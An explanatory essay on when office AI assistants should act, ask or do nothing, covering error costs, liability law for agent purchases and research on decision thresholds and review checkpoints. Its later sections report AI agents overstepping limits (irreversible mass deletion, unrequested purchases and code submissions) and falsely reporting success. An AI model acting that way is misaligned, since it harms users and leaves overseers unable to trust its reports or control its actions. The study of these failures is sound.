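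Other people can lose more than the user does. If nine colleagues wait ten minutes because nobody has told them whether the tenth is coming, they lose 90 minutes between them, or $90 at the same invented rate. Wrongly cancelling the meeting and rebooking it would have cost less, leaving aside the value of the meeting itself. Friday's later version therefore included a penalty for leaving the others without information, which grew as they waited.

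Unwanted actions and missed ones can also differ in how much they annoy the user. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, compared the two in an experiment with a scheduling assistant built into an imitation of Microsoft's Outlook. The assistant looked for meeting requests in emails and highlighted the sentences containing them. Clicking a highlight opened a shortcut with the date and time already filled in. If the assistant missed a request, the user had to notice it and enter the meeting by hand.

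The researchers prepared two versions, and each participant used one to deal with 20 emails. Both versions were right about ten emails and wrong about ten. One highlighted eight sentences that were not requests and missed two real requests, while the other missed eight real requests and wrongly highlighted two sentences. Many practitioners believed that users mind unwanted suggestions more than missed ones, and the researchers expected the same.

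The 325 participants whose answers counted preferred the version with more unwanted highlights. They rated its accuracy about 13 percentage points higher, although the two versions were equally accurate. On a seven-point scale of acceptance, which included whether they would use and recommend the program, they gave it 5.65, compared with 5.12 for the version that missed more requests. The researchers suggest that people could ignore a wrong highlight but had to read more carefully and type in the details when the program missed a request. They did not test this explanation by varying the work each error caused, but it fits the result.

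Ratings like these can't be treated as prices, because a user's annoyance can evidently change a good deal while the time lost stays about the same. In the same experiment, some participants were shown a short introduction to the program's limits, or a slider for choosing between more and fewer detections, before they began. They looked at it for about 15 seconds on average. Among people who used the version that missed more requests, acceptance was 5.23 for those who had seen an introduction and 4.56 for those who had not. Across both versions, the introductions made no significant difference to how quickly or accurately people completed the task. Anyone estimating C should therefore measure annoyance and lost time separately.

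This experiment also does not show that an assistant should act whenever it is in doubt, because the assistant only coloured a sentence and the user made every final decision. Kocielnik and colleagues limit their advice to programs of that kind and give an unsolicited purchase as an example of a more serious consequence. Since 2019, assistants have started to make such purchases and to send messages on their own, and neither Fowler nor the people who received Boyd's 500 messages could simply ignore the result. But those cases do not compare unwanted actions with missed ones at equal accuracy, so they cannot show how often users would still prefer the more active assistant.

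The prices can at least show why the answer might change. Using invented figures again, ignoring a wrong highlight takes five seconds and costs about 8 cents, while entering a missed meeting by hand takes two minutes and costs $2. The program can therefore make up to 24 wrong highlights for each extra request it catches before they cost more than they save. If the assistant instead accepts invitations without asking, a missed invitation still costs $2, but an unwanted acceptance that the user doesn't notice in time costs an hour in the wrong meeting, or $60. One such error costs as much as 30 missed invitations, even though the assistant may be reading the emails as accurately as before.

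## Who pays for the error

The error cost C falls on several people. Rebooking a wrongly cancelled ten-person meeting costs $50, of which only $5 is the user's own time, and the fifty delay notices cost the user nothing. A user who considers only his own losses will therefore give the assistant more freedom than his colleagues would.

### Inside the office

Nobody is billed for the five minutes that attendees lose when an assistant wrongly cancels a meeting. If they lose working time, their employer pays for it through their wages, and if they stay late to catch up, they lose their own time. A client also loses time, which neither the user nor the employer is likely to compensate. None of these people chose the assistant, and they may not know that a program cancelled the meeting, so they have no reason to ask the user to change its settings.

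The employer bears part of most of these losses, so it has more reason than any single user to count them all. But it would have to look for them, because colleagues have no obvious place to report a few wasted minutes.

Some users of Electric Elves also deliberately shifted burdens onto their colleagues. In the auctions for speakers, some let Friday decline for them so they didn't have to refuse in person. Some filled their calendars to look busy. Others volunteered just after giving a talk, when they could not be chosen again, to appear willing.

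When a user got out of giving the talk, a colleague had to give it instead. At the earlier price, the user saved $480 and the colleague lost the same amount, unless the colleague was keener to speak or already had the slides. Filling a calendar with invented commitments would also make real meetings harder to schedule.

Friday made no error in these cases, since it did what its own user wanted. A log of erroneous autonomous actions would not include them, and users might rate the assistant highly in a survey. In a group of nine, people can probably work out who is always busy when a talk comes up. An employer with thousands of staff would need to check whether the same few people end up doing the work that everyone else's assistants decline.

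### When an order binds the user

Unlike a wasted half-hour, a mistaken purchase raises the legal question of who owes the money. The merchant has delivered what somebody ordered, and the user has to pay unless the order did not bind him or he can undo it.

If a human assistant places the order, agency law applies. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the standard American summary of that law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. In an agency relationship, one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, may affect the principal's legal relations while acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An agent who stays within that authority binds the principal. An agent who exceeds it can still bind the principal if the principal's conduct gave the merchant good reason to believe the agent had authority, which lawyers call apparent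 authority. For example, a company that has always paid its office manager's catering bills will probably have to pay the next one, even if it has privately told him to spend less. It can then try to recover the money from him.

That last step fails with software. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the American law firm Proskauer, notes that AI tools are not legal persons and so cannot be liable themselves. Desai and Riedl also think agency law fits software badly, because incentives and penalties that work on people do not work on a program. They would rather treat agency law as a list of harms for developers to prevent.

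American law on electronic contracts avoids the problem by treating the program as a tool. The main text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that, according to Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, a program can form a contract with a person, or with another party's program even if no person was aware of what the programs did. Section 9 attributes an order placed by a program to whoever used the program. In the drafters' example, a company's computer orders goods when it receives certain stock figures, and the order is treated as the company's own. An office assistant that orders lunch through a company account could bind the employer in the same way.

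The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, although they foresaw software that learns from experience and left courts room to take account of it. They held that the user's intention comes from the programming and use of the machine, but Proskauer objects that the developer programs an office assistant and the user only uses it. The two may want different things, for instance if the developer makes the assistant favour a partner's shop. Proskauer doubts that such a small conflict would move liability away from the user.

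New York has its own electronic signature law, which does not mention electronic agents. Proskauer expects the state's courts to turn to the federal E-SIGN Act or look to the model law for guidance. The E-SIGN Act accepts contracts made by such programs as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person concerned.

### Undoing a mistaken order

Section 10 of the model law lets people undo some mistaken orders, but it protects shoppers from their own errors more than from their assistants' errors. It applies when an individual makes an error while dealing with the seller's program and that program gave no chance to prevent or correct it. To undo the order, the individual must promptly tell the seller, follow reasonable instructions for returning or destroying the goods, and not have used or benefited from them.

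In the unverified story of the 40 heads of garlic, the user's own agent chose the quantity. If a human shopper had typed "2" into a box that counted kilograms, on a site without a confirmation page, he could have returned the garlic as long as he had not cooked any of it. The National Conference explains in its comments that this right covers only human error, and that an error by an electronic agent is a system error to which other rules apply. With a confirmation page, the human shopper would lose the right too, because he would have had a chance to notice the mistake.

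Arizona's enacted version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, sets the same conditions and forbids the parties to change the right by agreement, so a shop cannot remove it in its terms. This does not help a user whose assistant's mistake falls outside the right.

Another part of section 10 may become more useful. If the two sides agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that side can escape the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. A shop that agreed to check every order against a customer's spending limit but failed to do so might lose the sale on this ground.

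Everything else falls under the parties' contract and the general law of mistake. The drafters say that, under that law, a party can escape a contract made by mistake if it did not bear the risk of the mistake and the other side had reason to know of it. A grocer who receives an order for two kilograms of garlic has no particular reason to suspect a mistake. Proskauer gives the example of a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and an assistant that buys 101 two-packs. A court might expect a pet shop to question that order, although the shop could reply that no person at the shop looked at it either.

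A user who loses a dispute with the shop may turn to the assistant's developer. Proskauer found that the makers of early AI devices disclaimed responsibility for what their products did and required users to cover claims that arose from using them. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce online terms that are too well hidden or too one-sided. If the terms are enforceable, the user generally bears the legal risk.

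### What the bank will refund

The customer's last resort is the card company or the bank. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* explains that federal rules let American customers dispute unauthorised charges and certain billing errors. But several large banks have warned that a customer who authorises an assistant to buy things may have to pay if it misunderstands.

Regulation Z, the federal rule for credit cards, defines unauthorised use as use by someone who had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder received no benefit. Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers, a payment is generally not unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A user who saves a card in a shopping account and gives the assistant the password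 has done nearly the same thing as handing over the card.

An explicit instruction not to buy would help the user, because the assistant would then have no actual authority to make the purchase. The bank could respond that the saved card and login gave the assistant apparent authority. This problem arises with Operator, which bought eggs after being asked only to find them.

Neither regulation was designed for programs that make their own choices, and the Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI* mentions potential gaps in how the underlying statutes apply to purchases that an agent starts. The association represents banks, which have an interest in how those gaps are filled, and it does not ask for immediate new regulation. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* quotes Aaron Painter, head of the identity-checking company Nametag,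 who says that banks view purchases by an authorised AI as the user's responsibility. That view is not a court ruling.

### What Target and American Express offer

Some companies have written their own rules. Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), updated on 22 March, let a customer authorise an AI agent to sign in, fill a cart, place orders and start returns. Anything the agent does within the permissions the customer approved counts as authorised by the customer. The customer must review the agent's activity and promptly report anything outside those permissions. Target does not guarantee that an agent will act as the customer intends, and it accepts no responsibility for the conduct of a third party's agent.

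A later sentence in Target's terms treats every purchase by an authorised agent as authorised, without mentioning the permissions. The difference would matter if a customer limited an agent to $50 and it spent $80. Target promises to judge disputes by the permissions in force at the time, the evidence of authorisation and the applicable law, so this customer would have an argument that the purchase was unauthorised. A customer with the same limit whose agent spent $45 on the wrong toaster would not have that argument, because the purchase was within the limit.

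These rules cover only agents that both the customer and Target have approved. Target prohibits all others, so anyone who sends OpenClaw to shop there is breaking the terms. Customers also accept responsibility for all activity in their accounts.

Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* and Wilkins's *Target Warns That If Its AI Shopping Agent Makes an Expensive Mistake* both report a Target spokesperson's statement that customers could still return or exchange what the agent bought under the ordinary policy. Headlines about the terms warned shoppers that they would pay for the agent's mistakes, but for an unwanted toaster, being able to return it matters more than who authorised the purchase. The customer still has to spend time packing it and sending it back. If that takes twenty minutes, it costs $20 at the rate used here, more than the price of many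 things an office assistant buys. A return also doesn't help someone who needed the right item that afternoon.

Shops may refund more than their terms require. Matt Maher, a retail technology consultant, said on a conference panel that if his agent bought an unwanted blazer from the Gap, he would still complain to the Gap and expect his money back (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*). He called this "perceptual liability". On the same panel, Courtney Robinson of the financial data company Akoya said that companies were negotiating liability with each other one by one, without a common standard. Mastercard has asked whether the retailer, the developer or the user should pay for a wrong purchase, and says it is still building the standards to decide this.

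American Express has gone furthest. In April 2026 it announced that it would protect customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error. The conditions in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* (2026) are narrow:

- The customer must hold an eligible American Express credit card issued in the United States.
- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its software kit.
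- The agent must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent, a record of what the customer approved, and the purchase must differ from it.
- The customer must first have started a return with the merchant, where that is possible.

The cover would then include the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. American Express may refuse a claim when nobody can verify what the user intended, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples of wording that could cause trouble. A request for two heads of garlic would be easier to check than a request for a nice lunch. The scheme also appears to exclude purchases by an agent that was asked only to look, since there would be no approved purchase to compare them with. The user would have to rely on the ordinary dispute process.

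This protection is probably not available yet. On its page in May 2026, American Express promised it "in the future", said that full terms would follow, and was still developing the specifications for registering agents. In November, Kiplinger described American Express as "currently" the only card provider offering such protection, but gave no start date and cited no terms. A user can't count on a refund until American Express has published the full terms and the user's assistant is registered.

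### A record of authorisation is not a refund

Settling any of these disputes depends on showing what the user allowed. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes an agent that is told to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and buys it anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the developer has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records can be accurate and still not connect the charge to the instruction.

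Part of the problem is that permission to use an account often lasts much longer than a single task. The user may have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, and the agent's digital token still allows a purchase. If the user tells the agent today not to buy, the shop cannot see that instruction because only the developer holds it.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents, supplies some of the missing evidence by recording the limits the user approved and the information each participant in the sale received. Luitel proposes also giving each task a reference that would appear in the records of every company involved. The shop would then check the user's limits before accepting the order.

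Such a record can help either side. If the user approved a shirt for up to $30 and the agent paid $45, the record shows that the agent exceeded its limit. If the agent paid $28 for a shirt in a colour the user hates, the record shows that the user authorised the purchase. Luitel points out that the protocol does not specify who bears the loss. It also does not specify how long each company must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it later. A user gets a refund only if some other rule provides for one, such as a returns policy or the cover that American Express has promised.

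Lawmakers have also concentrated on records. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for a user to record their actions as they happen. According to Luitel, it would not expressly require evidence connecting different companies' records. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) argues that existing law can already allocate liability, but that a practical way to prove delegated authority is missing. GLEIF oversees an international system of company identifiers, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Luitel's example of the shirt shows that the difficulty is real.

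### The position in the United Kingdom

Downes, in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, writes for the consumer organisation Which? that British payment regulations require "active consent" at the point of sale. This is largely why fully autonomous shopping agents are not readily available in Britain. A user who must approve every payment is unlikely to discover a purchase from a card alert, but may still approve the wrong one, and will then have plainly consented to it.

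Downes reports that the Competition and Markets Authority, the British consumer regulator, holds a retailer responsible if an agent it runs breaches consumer law, even if another company designed the agent. Retailers can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Desai and Riedl mention a similar Canadian case, in which Air Canada was held liable after its customer service software promised a price that the airline did not want to offer.

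This does not help a user whose own assistant misreads a correct price. Downes adds that nobody yet knows whether two payment protections, chargeback and Section 75, apply to purchases made within an AI platform. Section 75 allows a claim against the credit card company for items costing between £100 and £30,000, so it would not cover a small purchase such as a sandwich. The seller must also have broken the contract or misrepresented the goods, and a shop that delivers exactly what the assistant ordered has done neither.

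### Should the user or the developer pay?

Where the law leaves a choice, a common approach is to put the loss on whoever could have prevented the error most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to prevent it. The National Conference followed this reasoning in section 10 when it wrote the rule on security procedures and gave sellers an incentive to add confirmation pages.

There is a good case for leaving the loss with the user. The user knows what he wants, decides which accounts to connect, and can write "two heads of garlic" instead of "2". If developers refunded every regretted purchase, users would have less reason to write clear instructions, and someone who had changed his mind could blame the assistant. American Express evidently expects such claims, because it requires an approved intent that it can verify. Careful users would also pay for the refunds through higher prices.

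But some errors are beyond the user's control. A user cannot fix an assistant that sometimes skips its confirmation step, while the developer can fix it for everyone at once. Desai and Riedl therefore look to design for solutions. Agents usually act through other companies' software interfaces, which can limit what the agents do, and developers can make agents explain their actions in ways that let users prevent or reverse them.

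Having users check for errors can also cost more than the errors themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant places a million orders a month across all its users, that one in a thousand is wrong, and that each wrong order costs $20. The errors cost $20,000 a month. If users spent a minute checking each order, and their time is worth $1 a minute, the checking would cost $1 million. Leaving the loss with users gives them a reason to check, but at this error rate checking every order would cost fifty times as much as the errors. If the developer could remove the errors for less than $20,000 a month, the repair would save money overall.

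The same figures are a reason to insure against errors. A loss of $20,000 spread over a million orders comes to two cents an order, plus the cost of handling claims. An individual user can't easily buy cover for a $20 mistake, but a developer or payment company can include it in its fees. In *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026), Luke Gebb, an American Express executive, says the company already has a process for disputed charges. He expects agents to improve and customers who trust them to bring the company more transactions. Those transactions would give American Express a commercial reason to carry the loss, and it can also refuse to register an unreliable agent.

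Insurance has limits too. A faulty update could cause the same error in many accounts on one day, so an insurer could not assume that claims would arrive at a steady rate. People run agents like OpenClaw for themselves, so there may be nobody to collect a premium or pay a claim.

On balance, the developer should pay when the assistant breaks an explicit instruction or skips a confirmation that the developer promised, because the user has already done his part. The user should pay when the assistant reasonably followed a vague instruction, or when he approved an accurate description of the purchase. Dividing the cost this way would require the kind of records Luitel describes, and most developers' terms probably do not provide for it.

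It would also leave out everyone who is not a party to the purchase. The person who lost first place on the gym's waiting list had no contract with the agent's user or its developer, and a colleague who waits half an hour for a cancelled meeting has no charge to dispute. Since nobody is likely to repay these losses, whoever sets the assistant's permissions has to include them in C beforehand.

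## Deciding whether to act, ask or do nothing

An assistant that has thought of an action can take it, ask the user first, or do nothing. Besides the error cost C and the cost of asking k, the choice depends on p, the probability that the action is the one the user wants, and B, the benefit to everyone if the assistant takes an action the user wants.

### The basic rule

Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. If the assistant asks first, and the user answers promptly and correctly, the action goes ahead only when the user wants it. Asking therefore also gains B with probability p, but it loses k whatever the answer, so it is worth pB − k on average. Doing nothing is worth zero.

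The values of acting and asking both include pB, so it cancels when the two are compared. Acting is better than asking when the average loss from errors, (1 − p)C, is less than k, or equivalently when p exceeds 1 − k/C. Asking is better than doing nothing when pB exceeds k.

With the invented prices used earlier, the assistant should act without asking only above these probabilities:

| Action | C | If a question costs $1 | If a question costs $5 |
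|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering lunch | $15 | 93% | 67% |
| Cancelling a ten-person meeting | $50 | 98% | 90% |
| Accepting a presentation | $480 | 99.8% | 99% |

An assistant that picks the right lunch nine times in ten loses an average of $1.50 per order, so it should ask first if a question costs the user $1. If the user is busy and a question costs $5, it should order without asking. With the same accuracy on the presentation, the average loss would be $48, and the user would want to be asked even when busy.

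The table compares only acting and asking. Suppose the right lunch saves the user ten minutes, so that B is $10. If a question costs $1, the assistant should ask when p is between 10% and 93%, and do nothing when p is below 10%. At $5 a question, the range for asking shrinks to between 50% and 67%. At $6 it disappears, because at p = 60% all three options are worth zero. If a question costs more than $6, the assistant should order lunch when p is above 60% and otherwise do nothing.

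The rule slightly undervalues questions. It assumes that a "no" leaves things as they were, but a user who turns down the salmon may ask for the chicken, which the assistant can then order.

### Why colleagues' losses belong in C

If C included only the user's $5 share of the loss from the wrongly cancelled meeting, the threshold for cancelling without asking would drop from 98% to 80%. An assistant with a 90% chance of being right would then cancel, because the user's average loss of 50 cents is less than the $1 cost of a question. But his nine colleagues would together lose an average of $4.50 to save him that $1.

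An assistant that counted only the user's losses would never ask before sending a delay notice. An assistant that ignored the benefits to colleagues would make the opposite error. If the user gained nothing from telling nine people that he was late, it would have no reason to tell them, however long they waited.

Scerri and colleagues found that most earlier research on adjustable autonomy concentrated on one agent and one user, and left out how wrong or late decisions harm the rest of a team.

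### LookOut

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that made the same three-way choice. Horvitz developed it at Microsoft to work with Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to look at their calendar or make an appointment. It could then stay silent, open a dialogue to ask them, or fill in an appointment for them to edit and save.

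Horvitz assigned a value from zero to one to each of four outcomes: the program acts or does not act, and the user either wants the service or does not. The expected value of acting rises with the probability that the user wants the service, and at one probability it equals the expected value of doing nothing. Above that probability, the program should act.

Asking first adds a third line. Asking someone who does not want an appointment usually annoys him less than creating one, but asking someone who does want one is slower than creating it. The line for asking is therefore above the other two in the middle, which gives one threshold between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting. The basic rule above is a special case in which doing nothing is always worth zero and asking subtracts the same amount whether or not the question is welcome.

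The threshold for acting should change with the user's situation. An unwanted window does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so the threshold should rise. It should fall when the user is in a hurry, because a missed appointment may then do more harm than usual.

LookOut's first estimates came from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It then kept learning from whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message. Users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold is easier, but it still implies a judgment about how much worse an error is than a question. Someone who lets an assistant act at 90% confidence is treating an error as ten times as bad as a question. That ratio may be right for lunch but is far too low for a presentation.

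LookOut also made its questions and errors less disruptive. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before they opened the calendar themselves, and LookOut waited about that long before making its offer. If it couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing. Even when its guess was completely wrong, the user only had to close a window.

An assistant that sends the acceptance itself has no such protection, so drafting should be a separate option. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) distinguishes four options: staying silent, asking, assisting with a suggestion or draft, and acting. When the user is invited to speak, a draft reply takes him about as long to read as a question would, and if he likes it, he has nothing left to write.

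Scerri and colleagues object that LookOut's method does not account for the harm caused by waiting for an answer. LookOut withdrew a question that the user ignored, but that is harmless only if nobody else needs the decision.

### Simpler rules

Estimating p, B, C and k for every decision is a lot of work, and Scerri and colleagues describe two simpler rules from earlier research. Under the first, the agent hands the decision to the user whenever it is too uncertain, and under the second, whenever an error could cause significant harm.

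Asking whenever p is below some fixed level ignores the stakes. With a cut-off of 90%, the assistant could accept presentations at an average loss of up to $48 each. Raising the cut-off to 99.8% would prevent this, but the assistant would then ask about almost every lunch.

The rule of asking whenever the possible harm is large has the opposite flaw. It lets the assistant order lunch with only an even chance of being right, at an average loss of $7.50 that a $1 question would have prevented. The assistant also has to ask about a presentation the user almost certainly wants. But the rule doesn't need p, which is a great advantage. Today's consumer assistants use a version of it when they ask before every purchase or email.

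*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a full calculation with simpler rules. In the full calculation, a language model lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, and simulates the user's possible answers to a question. The question's value is the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best action now. The model asks only if that value exceeds the cost of the question. For a yes-or-no question about a single action, the value is the smaller of pB and (1 − p)C, so the method reduces to the basic rule.

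One test mixed two guessing games. The model had to identify either an animal from a list of 100, for one point, or a patient's illness from a list of 15, for ten. The competing methods included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. The researchers tried nine settings for these and compared their own method with whichever did best.

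With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 points per question, the calculation scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best competitor. When the penalty was 0.10 points, it scored 1.38, below the 2.28 scored by a 50% confidence threshold. At 0.20 points it scored −0.96, so the model would have done better by asking nothing, which scores zero. The calculation evidently overvalued questions when the penalty was high.

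Dong and colleagues report that the calculation matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions across all their tests, which also covered choosing flights and shopping online from vague requests. In the guessing games, the best confidence threshold fell from 90% to 50% as the penalty for asking rose. The formula 1 − k/C predicts this fall, which is a good reason not to use the same threshold for every decision. However, the model chose from prepared questions with a limited set of answers, whereas an office assistant also has to come up with the question.

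### When language models ask

Most office assistants now run on language models, which behave as if they had a threshold even though nobody has to program one into them. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same formula, 1 − k/C, and measures how far eight models depart from it.

The models had to predict decisions that real people had made, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each model received a hint giving the accuracy of a simple prediction in that situation. It made its own prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human. The researchers defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it passed half its cases to a human.

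The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for two other models, which would pass on more than half their cases even if they were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-nano, for example, had a threshold of 91%. Switching an assistant to a different model may therefore change how often it asks, even if the employer changes no other settings.

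Telling the models the penalty for errors helped some of them. When an error was penalised four times as heavily as a question, a model should have acted without asking only if it was at least 75% likely to be right. GPT-5-mini made the choice with the lower expected penalty in 64.7% of cases without being told the penalty, 75.8% when the prompt stated it, and 87.1% when the model also reasoned for longer before answering. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, stating the penalty made almost no difference by itself (62.0% against 63.9%), but adding longer reasoning raised the figure to 78.8%.

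DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint and calculating the expected cost. The model then made the choice with the lower expected cost almost every time, including on a task it had not been trained on. When they removed the hint, its score on two of the tasks fell to about 84%, because it invented an accuracy figure and calculated correctly from that. Teaching a model the rule therefore seems easier than getting a trustworthy p.

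*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) found much the same in tests where models could look something up before answering, but incurred a penalty for doing so. Without explicit probabilities, the models sometimes mentioned the penalty but did not consistently base their decisions on it, and one model looked things up almost every time, however large the penalty. Giving them the probabilities brought their choices closer to the best ones.

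Models may also fail to ask when the stakes are obvious. In a test case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions moved from archiving some items to deleting a great many. Google's Gemini 3 Flash deleted them and reported success without mentioning that the deletion was irreversible. In another case, only an insufficient balance stopped a transfer of $5 million. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often models behave this way, but they do show how p can be misjudged. A request that is suddenly much larger than the previous ones may well be a mistake, even when an explicit instruction seems to leave almost no doubt about what the user wants.

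Users complain both when agents ask too little and when they ask too much. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failed delegation, has a separate category for each complaint. One user had asked for a few small changes to some code and was annoyed that the agent also submitted them to the shared project without asking.

### How often to stop during a long task

The basic rule treats each action separately, but in a long task one error can make every later step wrong. An assistant that picks the wrong date for a workshop will then book the wrong room and invite people for the wrong day.

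*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the share of an assistant's actions that the user should review. If errors do not affect later actions, the user should review everything when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise nothing. If unreviewed errors feed into one another, it can be best to review only some actions. In the book's example, the assistant should take 78% of its actions without review when the expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost, but only 8% when the harm is 80% of that cost. The formula does not show which actions to review.

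In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where the checks should go. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for jobs such as booking a hotel. Seven disliked checking only at the end. After finding a wrong result, participants typically read through the agent's steps from the beginning, corrected the first error and waited for the agent to redo the rest.

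The researchers turned this pattern into a calculation. For each possible place to stop, it adds the time the check takes to the expected time for finding and correcting any mistakes made since the last check and redoing the work. It works backwards from the end of the task to select the stops that take the least time overall. In one five-step example, the agent got the first two steps right only 70% of the time and the later ones 85% to 90% of the time. After a check at step one, the best schedule had further checks at steps two and three and at the end.

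Forty-eight people tested the method with a simulated agent that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the calculated checks and once with a single check at the end. The calculated checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

The extra checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. For the workshop, it would make sense for the assistant to confirm the date before doing anything else.

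An office should expect smaller savings than these. The researchers planted an error in every run they compared, and when an assistant makes no mistakes, extra checks only take time. The participants were also sitting in front of the agent, so checks did not interrupt other work. In the researchers' simulations, it was best to space checks further apart when each one took longer. For a 16-step task, they calculated that it was best to check at nearly every step if the agent got 70% of steps right, but only once, at the end, if it got 99% right.

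Zhou and colleagues counted only time, so their schedule treats sending an email to the wrong person as a mistake the agent can fix by redoing the step. They suggest that future versions count more than time and require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### When p is wrong

Accepting presentations without asking is worthwhile only if the assistant is wrong less than once in 480 times. Suppose it estimates p at 99.9% when the true figure is 97.9%. It will accept, expecting to lose 48 cents on average, but will lose about $10. If it instead estimates 97.9% when the true figure is 99.9%, it will ask an unnecessary question and waste about 50 cents.

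Overconfidence is much more harmful than underconfidence when an error is far worse than a question. It also seems to be more common. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and situation. Users can also misjudge how accurate an assistant is. Many participants in Zhou and colleagues' study considered online shopping trivial and expected few checks, although agents often failed at it.

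Few users will ever have enough records to tell 99.8% from 98%, so an assistant should ask before accepting any presentation. For lunch, where the threshold is 93% or lower, a rough estimate of p may be enough.

### When the user approves without reading

The rule assumes that the user's answer is correct. If he instead approves a share r of the wrong proposals because he doesn't read them properly, asking prevents only the remaining errors, and acting is better than asking when p exceeds 1 − k/((1 − r)C). When r is one half, the threshold for lunch falls from 93% to 87%.

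Asking protects the user less if he tends to miss errors. When the assistant has a 90% chance of being right about a presentation, asking a careful user costs $1. Asking a user who misses half the errors costs $25 on average, including $24 for presentations he should have refused. If he approves everything, asking is useless, and the assistant should do nothing unless p, its chance of being right, exceeds C/(B + C), where B is the benefit of acting correctly and C is the cost of a mistake.

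*CAPTURE* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which the user's answer has a fixed chance of being wrong in either direction. It proves that asking can still improve decisions if the question imposes a small enough burden and the answer is accurate enough, but it makes no claim about how accurate real answers are.

### When nobody can agree on a price

Some losses, such as offending a division director, have no obvious price, but the rule can still help. Acting is better than asking only when C is less than k/(1 − p), which is $20 if p is 95% and a question costs $1. Rebooking the meeting with the director costs $10, so the user only has to decide whether offending the director would be worse than losing another $10. Most people could decide that without putting an exact figure on the offence.

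This does not work if the people affected disagree. The user may think moving a meeting is trivial, while a colleague who arranged childcare to attend it does not. *Proactive Service Agents* combines interruptions, errors and lost privacy into a single score, but someone still has to choose the weights. Whatever the weights, the paper allows an agent to ask for permission but not to act when it does not know whether it has authority for an external action.

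*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that limits how often an agent acts alone when help would have improved the result, and has the agent ask for help as rarely as that limit allows. An employer could, for example, accept one avoidable error in every hundred calendar changes. This avoids putting a value on each error, and agreeing on a limit may be easier than agreeing on how much a colleague's annoyance matters. But a simple count gives a cancelled coffee the same weight as a cancelled client meeting, so the employer would need a separate limit for each.

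## Checking how often the assistant is right

An assistant that accepts presentations without asking should be right at least 99.8% of the time, so someone has to measure how often it is right. Published success rates mostly measure how often an agent finishes a task, which is different from p, its chance of proposing the right action.

Suppose a cautious assistant and a bold one each receive 100 lunch requests, and each orders the right meal 80 times. The cautious assistant gives up on 15 of the remaining requests and orders the wrong meal five times. The bold one orders the wrong meal 20 times. Both have a success rate of 80%. But the cautious assistant is right in 80 of its 85 orders, so its p is 94%, while the bold one's is 80%. If a question costs $1, the cautious assistant can order lunch alone and the bold one should ask.

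### Keeping a record

To estimate p, the user can pick one kind of action, such as weekday lunches, and have the assistant propose each one before acting. The estimate is the share of proposals the user wanted. Requests that led to no proposal should be counted separately, and so should anything the assistant did that nobody requested.

An accuracy rate that combines different kinds of action can hide repeated failures at one of them. An assistant that files 990 emails correctly and wrongly accepts ten invitations to give presentations is right 99% of the time, even though it got every invitation wrong.

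The results should come from the calendar or the shop's records, not from the assistant's reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with what had changed in the system. In one set of tests, agents falsely claimed success more than ten times as often when only the agent controlled the system as when an independent process could verify its actions.

Using another AI model to do the counting is also risky. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested ten AI judges on recordings of agents using computers. The best judge correctly labelled 24.1% of 232 harmful side effects, and two judges labelled none. The judges may have noticed that something was wrong and put it in another category, but an estimate of p depends on the category.

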